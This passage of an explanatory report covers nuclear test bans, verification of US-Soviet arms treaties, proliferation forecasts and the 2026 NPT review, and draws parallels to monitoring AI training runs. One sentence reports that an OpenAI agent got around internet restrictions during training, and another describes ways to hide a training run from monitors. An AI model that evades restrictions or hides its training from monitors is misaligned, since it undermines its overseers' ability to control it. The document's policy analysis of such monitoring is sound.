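The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. The limit also had little effect on weapons, because designers could test a larger warhead at reduced power and calculate how it would perform at full power. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts how the treaty stalled in the Senate for years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. These arguments arose partly because shock waves travel better through the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

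### The comprehensive ban

The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992, and negotiations for a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. India blocked the consensus the conference required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) calls this an unusual way to conclude a disarmament treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it. Russia, China and Britain wanted this condition so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay outside, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

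The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, but testing has almost stopped. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea held six tests between 2006 and 2017, with yields that rose from less than a kiloton to probably well over 100 kilotons. A ban that was not in force could not stop North Korea, whose government was willing to live under sanctions.

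The United States replaced nuclear tests with simulations and experiments. Supercomputers model each stage of an explosion, giant lasers create similar temperatures and pressures in tiny targets, and underground experiments compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Since the 1990s the heads of the weapons laboratories have reported every year on whether the arsenal still works, and they have not asked to resume explosive testing. But the simulations were checked against data from a thousand real tests, while China has conducted only about 45. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* therefore warned that new American tests would let rivals catch up.

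India may be the clearest example of this restraint. It announced in 1998 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, but K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the tests, said in 2009 that the fusion stage had produced less energy than planned. Other Indian officials disputed this. If Santhanam was right, India has gone 28 years without a test that would show whether it had fixed the problem.

### Listening for explosions

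The treaty also created an organisation in Vienna to detect violations. Its monitoring network already operates, although the treaty has not taken effect, and will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. Seismic stations record tremors, underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, and infrasound sensors pick up low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations detect radioactive particles and gases, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. More than 90% of the network is ready, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in November 2026. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and still sends data from them.

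Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, says the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It picked up all six North Korean tests, and after the first, a station in Canada found traces of radioactive xenon. It also recorded the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

A country can still hide a small nuclear test by carrying it out in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock wave. In 1966 an American test inside a salt cavity in Mississippi reduced the signal about seventyfold. Larger explosions need larger cavities, however, and these are hard to dig in secret. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off conventional explosives in a cavity in Nevada to learn to recognise such signals (NNSA 2026). *U.S.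 Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) reports that American officials suspect China of testing secretly in this way. China denies it. Inspectors could settle such a dispute by visiting the site, but they will have no right to do so until the treaty takes effect. In November about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia.

### Testing in late 2026

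In October 2025 President Trump told the Pentagon to begin testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with its rivals. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, so he might have meant missiles. Days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. A year later, the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

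Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban treaty in 2023 to match the United States, which has never ratified it. Although 179 countries have joined the treaty, it now lacks nine of the 44 ratifications required for it to take effect, including those of China, India, Pakistan and North Korea (The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026)). According to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov promised "proportionate" countermeasures in November 2026 if anyone tested, and said it would be too optimistic to rule out a resumption of testing.

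Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention testing. They announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The halt in testing therefore depends on each government expecting that the others would test if it did.

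### Limits on AI training

Like a nuclear test, a training run is often the only way for developers to learn what a design can do. Several laws already single out large runs. The European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, and California and New York use 10²⁶ to decide which developers have to publish safety plans. None of these laws caps the size of a run.

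Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a threshold and let monitors check it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would surprise the other. He thinks this might suit both countries if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did expect that would have no reason to warn its rival.

An AI training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for three months and use around 40 megawatts of electricity. Satellites can see a data centre of that size, and records of chip sales and power supply can help to identify it. But while a nuclear explosion sends out a seismic signal that its owner cannot switch off, a data centre training a model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. A developer could also hide the run by splitting it between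 several sites, much as a country can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Monitors would therefore need access to the chips or to records of their use.

Governments limiting AI training would face a dispute like the one over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Suppose a country had five million H100s and monitors could account for 99% of them. The missing 50,000 could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two months. Governments would have to decide how many missing chips they could tolerate, knowing that a more thorough search would reveal more commercial and military secrets.

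Companies have also paused training without any treaty. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on hold until 28 August and had stopped some other training for two weeks. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training, and the company said it would pause training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported.

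These pauses were shorter than the nuclear moratorium of 1958, and neither company made its pause conditional on the other's. Both companies paused because of safety problems, so they had their own reasons to keep their pauses, but rivals had only the companies' word that training had stopped. The Soviet Union could begin a large series of tests as soon as it left the moratorium in 1961, because it had kept preparing during the halt. An AI company can similarly continue research and buy chips while a training run is on hold.

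A lasting cap on training runs could also push progress elsewhere, as the 1963 treaty did. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years under a fixed cap, a developer could train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computation. Governments would therefore have to agree on how fast to lower the cap as well as where to set it.

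Developers can also get better results by using more computation when they run a model. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the foundation's test of abstract reasoning, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation on the same questions. A limit on training would not have prevented this gain. A limit on a country's total computing power would cover both training and use, but it would be much harder to get governments to accept because it would also restrict ordinary AI services.

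The countries that had run the most tests lost the least when testing stopped. A cap on training would similarly favour companies that had already trained large models, because they could use those models to train smaller ones. China refused to sign the 1963 treaty partly because it saw the treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their lead, and it could object to an AI cap on the same grounds.

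## How did the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit their arsenals?

The test bans did not limit the number of weapons, and by the end of the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than a thousand long-range missiles. In 1972 they signed their first agreements to limit these forces. At first they relied on satellites to check each other's compliance, and from 1987 they also admitted inspectors. The last limits ended in February 2026.

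In the names of the agreements, SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ABM for anti-ballistic missile, INF for Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. A delivery vehicle is a missile or bomber that carries nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | Main limits | Means of checking | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers frozen: United States 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, Soviet Union 1,618 and up to 950 | Satellites and other remote sensors | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
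| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites each, cut to one in 1974, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and other remote sensors | United States left in 2002 |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Remote sensors, with limits on encrypting data from missile tests | Never ratified; United States exceeded it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Remote sensors, plus on-site inspections until 2001 | United States left in 2019 |
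| START I (1991) | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads each | Remote sensors, data exchanges and on-site inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles each | Remote sensors, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

### Why agreement became possible

Soviet leaders had little reason to accept limits while they were behind, because a freeze would have made their inferiority permanent. By 1970 they had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, which had stopped at 1,054 and was putting several warheads on individual missiles instead. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more launchers because the Americans had more bombers and a lead in multiple warheads. The result was rough parity, which both leaders could defend at home.

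Each government also had to accept that its cities were open to retaliation, and the ABM Treaty legally committed both to remaining vulnerable. The United States closed its only missile defence site, in North Dakota, in 1976, within months of finishing it.

The weapons were also easy to count. A missile silo takes many months to dig, and a submarine's launch tubes are visible when it is in port. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide the launchers that the agreements limited. Soviet negotiators were so secretive that they worked from American figures for their own forces, and their government supplied official totals only for SALT II.

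### Launchers first, warheads later

A warhead is about the size of an adult and sits under a missile's nose cone or in a bunker, where satellites cannot see it. SALT I therefore limited launchers but not warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for its largest missiles, and it later fitted most of those missiles with up to ten warheads each. This made room for as many as 3,080 warheads without any new launchers.

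The two governments had discussed banning missiles with multiple warheads in 1970. The United States offered a ban if inspectors could visit Soviet sites, a condition it expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested such a missile, offered to ban production but not testing. The American lead in these missiles lasted about five years, after which the larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than the American ones. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of multiple warheads earlier.

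SALT II used missile tests, which radars and radio receivers could follow, to determine which missiles counted as having multiple warheads. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted as having them. START I also assigned each missile type a number of warheads, such as ten for the largest Soviet missile. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was possible only because inspectors could check the missiles in person.

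### Inspectors at the missile bases

Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty, because the main missile it banned, the Soviet SS-20, travelled on a truck and could be kept in a garage. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, as in the 1963 dispute over test-ban visits, but Gorbachev reversed this policy. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, his government agreed to admit foreign inspectors to check on military exercises and gave up the right to refuse them.

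Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles. American inspectors also spent 13 years outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, because the factory still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the banned SS-20's. They could measure large containers leaving the plant and X-ray some of them. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah.

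American officials disliked inspections too. In early 1987 Reagan's negotiators asked for the right to visit any site at any time. When Moscow showed that it might agree, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and arms companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. Washington then settled for inspections at listed sites.

New START limited what inspectors learned. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Ten of the 18 yearly inspections were for bases with deployed weapons. If a country had lied about a fifth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one lie. The two countries carried out 328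 inspections under the treaty.

### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that both build up their arms often end up poorer and no safer than if neither had. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to stop because access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses for the other side to use in a later war. The same problem hampered the talks of 1946. Coe and Vaynman tested their explanation on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

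The argument can be written with two thresholds. Let c be the least that a country must learn about its rival to catch cheating in time, and s the most that the rival can reveal without becoming easier to attack. An agreement is possible only if

c ≤ s.

Weapons that are easy to see lower c. Forces that can survive a first strike raise s, because an attacker gains little from knowing where they are.

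Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal failed in the way the theory predicts. He suggested that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, and Khrushchev dismissed this as spying. The Soviet Union had few weapons that could reach the United States, and photographs would have shown both how few there were and where to bomb them. It had reason to fear this. In September 1961, after American satellites had revealed only a handful of Soviet long-range missiles, the White House aide Carl Kaysen worked out how a small surprise attack might destroy them. Kennedy did not adopt the plan. Open Skies is an imperfect test of the theory, because Eisenhower later said he had expected a refusal.

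By 1972 both thresholds had moved. Each country could count the other's launchers by satellite without permission, so c was low. The Soviet Union had well over a thousand silos as well as missile submarines, so the United States could not have prevented retaliation even if it had known the location of every silo. SALT I succeeded under these conditions. The theory also explains why no treaty limited warheads in storage, since checking those would have required access to the bunkers.

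Coe and Vaynman's argument explains the INF Treaty less well. Soviet forces were about as secure in 1983, when Moscow walked out of the INF talks, as in 1987, when it agreed to inspections. The main difference was that Gorbachev had taken power, and he feared an American attack less than his predecessors had. The argument can accommodate this if s depends on how threatened a leader feels, but then it is hard to know before a negotiation whether a deal is possible.

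### Cheating and collapse

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide a national missile defence. Soviet officials said this one was for tracking satellites. In 1989, after six years of argument, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it. During the dispute, the Reagan administration reinterpreted the same treaty to allow more testing of its own planned defences.

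President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect and would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty prohibited, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not settle the matter. President Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2019, also objecting that it did not bind China.

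New START broke down over the war in Ukraine. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western sanctions gave the United States an unfair advantage. In February 2023 Putin suspended the treaty but said that Russia would stay within its limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired. The two governments did not formally agree to this, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

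### The Shenzhen summit

Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, while China has long insisted that the United States and Russia make large cuts first. At their Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the pledge included no limits on their arsenals. According to The Korea Times, Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions.

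In a small sign of movement, Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand for American and Russian cuts (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Trump told Fox News, however, that the Chinese were asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him. American and Chinese officials last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington broke off its regular talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

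Reagan and Gorbachev first made the statement about nuclear war in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to prepare the way for the INF Treaty and START I. But their negotiators were already discussing missiles in Geneva, and the two arsenals were roughly equal. China's arsenal is still far smaller than the American or Russian one. An equal ceiling for all three countries would either force enormous American and Russian cuts or let China expand its arsenal several times over. Under unequal ceilings, China would have to accept the kind of permanent inferiority that Soviet leaders had refused.

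### Hotlines for AI

Rivals that cannot agree on limits can still try to avoid accidents. In the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the first hotline. American presidents used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026). The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred American and Soviet ships and aircraft from simulating attacks on each other, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. These confidence-building measures did not limit either country's weapons.

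The same commentary puts the AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 in this category, because they set no limits and include no verification. The dialogue had begun that month within the trade talks, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. As an example of what a channel might be for, the commentary cites an episode from spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. By its account, Washington and Beijing came close to fighting because of false intelligence that an AI system had produced.

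A hotline for AI incidents will be harder to run than a naval one. When two ships collide, both governments know it happened and whose ships were involved. The victim of an AI-run cyberattack may not know who is behind it, and a government that had ordered the attack could use the hotline to call it an accident. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the line, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A hotline also depends on both sides being willing to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

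Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use their follow-up exchange in November to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They set the session for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, but it is not yet clear what it produced. The month's main result came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

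This appears to go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's preferred term for AI). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

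Military contacts are also growing, though slowly. American and Chinese officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss encounters at sea. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December.

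### Declaring large training runs

Daley's reference case, an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, would go a step beyond the incident channel. National laws would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep records of chip use that they could not secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for limited access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

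Chips in a large data centre are roughly like missile silos in 1972, because monitors can count them without learning much about how their owners use them. Training runs are more like warheads because inspecting them could reveal secrets. The records that monitors need to check a training run might show how efficiently a company trains its models, and advance notice of a run would let a rival know when sabotage would do the most damage.

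AI agreements may be able to use a counterpart to New START's warhead covers. Daley describes chips that could use cryptography to prove how much computation they had done without disclosing the training method. But he warns that solving one monitoring problem can make another worse. If monitors see less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI tools would help monitors find cheating, but would also help them infer secrets from the records they receive.

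Daley borrows methods from arms control but doubts that its strategic logic applies to AI, because a race for a permanent lead may lack the parity and mutual vulnerability behind some nuclear agreements. In the terms used above, s might be very low for the leader. That could change if both governments believed that neither could keep a lead for long, or that an uncontrolled system would endanger them equally. The two governments probably started with the incident channel because it can work without either belief and without access to data centres.

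## Why do so few states have nuclear weapons?

The arms treaties limited only the two largest arsenals. Governments also worried about how many other states would build the bomb, and in the early 1960s they expected far more than the nine that have it today.

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had hope of a test ban. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Kennedy was defending the test ban talks, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

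The world had two nuclear-armed states at the end of 1949, three in 1959, six in 1969, seven in 1979, nine in 1989, eight in 1999 and nine in 2009. This count includes India from its first test in 1974. The dates for Israel, Pakistan and South Africa are approximate because all three built their bombs in secret. The number fell in the 1990s because South Africa dismantled its weapons.

### The countries on the lists

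American intelligence agencies began regular estimates of nuclear proliferation in June 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2005), after France and China had started weapons programmes and civilian reactors had begun to spread. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) compares six decades of forecasts with what happened. The table scores five of these forecasts, mostly from Yusuf's account. A forecast gets credit for each country it named that ever built a bomb or exploded a device, even after the forecast's deadline.

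| Forecast | Countries on the list | Countries that built |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden, able to build within ten years | France |
| Defense Secretary McNamara, February 1963 | China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel, by 1973 | China, Israel, India, South Africa |
| Intelligence estimate, 1966 | India, and perhaps Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa with outside help | India, Pakistan, South Africa |
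| Leonard Beaton, a strategist, 1966 | 24 countries between 1975 and 1995, including Canada, Greece, Mexico and Indonesia | Pakistan, South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain | Pakistan, South Africa |

None of these lists included North Korea.

According to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004), Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons drew on a secret memorandum that McNamara had sent him a month earlier. McNamara thought that eight more countries could have the bomb by 1973, and that many others could follow because its cost might fall by a factor of two to five. By 1973, only two more countries, China and Israel, had the bomb.

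In June 1963 the intelligence agencies listed eight countries that could build a bomb within a decade. The published version hid the names, so Lavoy assumed they matched McNamara's list. A fuller version of the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), released in 2026, showed that the agencies had listed Canada and Italy where McNamara had Australia and South Africa. The next table compares the agencies' estimates of how fast each country could test a device with McNamara's ratings of how much it wanted one.

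| Country | Time from decision to first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Very low | Never built |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Moderate to high | Built, probably by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Unclear | Never built |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Moderate | Never built |
| India | 4–5 years | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Low | Never built |
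| Japan | 5–6 years | Very low, but depends on China | Never built |
| China | Programme already under way | High | Tested in 1964 |

Motivation predicted the outcome much better than how soon a state could build a bomb. Canada could have tested first but never tried. McNamara rated Egypt's motivation as moderate to high, though he thought the country was more than ten years from a bomb. Lavoy notes that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons and that both refused.

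The analysts had distinguished between a country's ability to build nuclear weapons and its intention to do so. They judged that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel probably would. They also thought China was more likely to test a weapon in late 1964 than in early 1964, and it did so that October. Two years earlier, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) had called it unlikely that Canada, Italy, Australia and four smaller European countries would start a programme soon, although it expected many of them to keep the option open.

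At his press conference, Kennedy did not mention whether countries wanted nuclear weapons, and many independent experts ignored the question too. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to, but he had only four cases, all of them great powers. The 1966 estimate did well because the analysts dropped the rich countries that could build a bomb but showed little interest in doing so. After India's test in 1974, the lists of likely nuclear states grew longer again. Many experts expected chains of countries to arm in response to each other, but India's test led only Pakistan to build a bomb.

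Forecasters also overestimated how many countries would succeed if they tried. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2013) counts 17 projects that had a firm commitment from a country's leaders. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years. Hymans thinks the later projects did worse mainly because they were badly managed. Most were in countries whose rulers interfered in technical decisions and promoted loyal people over competent ones. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium.

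Seventeen cases are too few to settle the question. By 1970 most of the countries with strong institutions had stopped trying to build nuclear weapons, so the later projects were in countries with weaker institutions. But the failures show that money and published physics were not enough to build a bomb.

A forecast can also fail because people act on it. Lavoy credits the slower spread of nuclear weapons partly to President Johnson, who made preventing it a priority. Johnson's policy may explain West Germany's restraint, since its interest in the weapons depended on what Washington did. It explains less about Canada and Italy, because the analysts already thought them unwilling to build the weapons in 1963, five years before the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature.

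### The bargain in the treaty

In 1961, Ireland persuaded the UN General Assembly to call for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union took until 1968 to write one, largely because Moscow would not accept any text that let West Germans share in a NATO nuclear force. Washington had proposed the force to reduce German interest in a national bomb. The force never came into being, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970.

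The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify.

| Article | What members agreed | Main weakness or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states will not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them | Whether American bombs at allied bases in Europe are consistent with this |
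| II | All other members will not make or acquire nuclear weapons | Members may still develop technology that takes them close to a bomb |
| III | These other members will accept IAEA safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material | How much inspectors may see |
| IV | All members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and should share the technology | Whether the right covers enrichment |
| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | No deadline |
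| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | A member can leave with the technology it acquired while inside |

The non-nuclear members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would do the same, which probably mattered more to many of them. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to continue the treaty, and in 1995 the members made it permanent.

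The NPT now has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and neither did South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. The total usually includes North Korea, because the members have never formally settled its status. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced in 1993 that it was leaving, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it therefore owed only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006 and is the only state that has left the treaty and built one. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, but neither built a bomb.

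Progress on disarmament is harder to judge. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads when the treaty took effect, about 70,000 in 1986 and 12,187 in January 2026. The nuclear powers cite the fall since 1986 as proof that they have kept their side of the bargain. Critics reply that the cuts came from bilateral agreements and the end of the Cold War, that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons, and that no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals since February 2026. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that Article VI obliges states to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion.

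In January 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which President Johnson had appointed after the Chinese test, warned him that other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The race continued for another two decades, yet nearly all of those countries still have no nuclear weapons. Most evidently had reasons not to build them that did not depend on American or Soviet cuts. But the lack of disarmament has made non-nuclear states angrier, and much of the support for the Ban Treaty comes from that anger.

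### The failed review of 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, did not put the eight-page draft forward because he could see there was no consensus.

Viet said that an important reason the conference ended without a deal was paragraph 15 of the draft, which stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats who spoke anonymously for Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear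 sites. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association described the two positions the same way in NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*.

Negotiators had already removed several passages by the last day to save the document. Geo News (2026) reported that earlier drafts had included an accusation that Iran had broken its obligations, an expression of concern about North Korea's weapons, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

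The two previous conferences also failed over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. Focusing less on these issues would make agreement easier, but Viet said more than one part of the text caused difficulties. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, a commentary for the UN's disarmament research institute, still found divisions in November over disarmament, the spread of weapons and civilian nuclear energy.

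A failed review does not change the members' legal obligations. No country left the treaty after the failures of 2015 and 2022, and the members have already made arrangements for the next review cycle in 2031, according to Vietnam News Agency's *11th NPT Review Conference under Vietnam’s Presidency concludes*. But Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The members have not agreed on any new steps since 2010, which makes it easier for a government that wants to leave to argue that the bargain no longer holds.

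### Why states want the bomb, or do without it

Scott Sagan offered three explanations in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). In the most familiar, the security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival has it or might get it. The Soviet Union responded to the United States, India to China, and Pakistan to India. The model fits most of the nine nuclear states but predicts more nuclear states than exist. Japan, Germany, Turkey and Vietnam all have nuclear-armed neighbours or near neighbours, and none has built a bomb.

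Sagan's domestic politics model focuses on the people who would benefit from a bomb, such as scientists who want funding, officers who want a weapon and politicians who want votes. India first tested in 1974, ten years after China did. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was facing a national railway strike at the time and badly needed support. In the norms model, governments care about how the bomb affects their country's image. President Charles de Gaulle saw it as proof that France was still a great power. After 1970, a new bomb increasingly marked a country as a rule-breaker, so it became less attractive to leaders who wanted respect.

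Alliances explain many of the cases that the security model gets wrong. A country that trusts an American promise to defend it has less need for its own nuclear weapons. Analysts in 1960 expected West Germany and most other European allies not to build them as long as the promise was credible. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists such commitments among the main barriers to proliferation, along with treaties and penalties. The protector also gains leverage, because it can threaten to end its protection. But Britain and France built their own bombs while allied with the United States, and de Gaulle doubted that any American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris.

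In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen argues that leaders who rely on trade and foreign investment to stay in power avoid the bomb because it would frighten investors and bring sanctions, while leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalism have less to lose. This explains why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan differ from North Korea, Iraq and Libya. It fits India less well, because India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, seven years after it began to open its economy.

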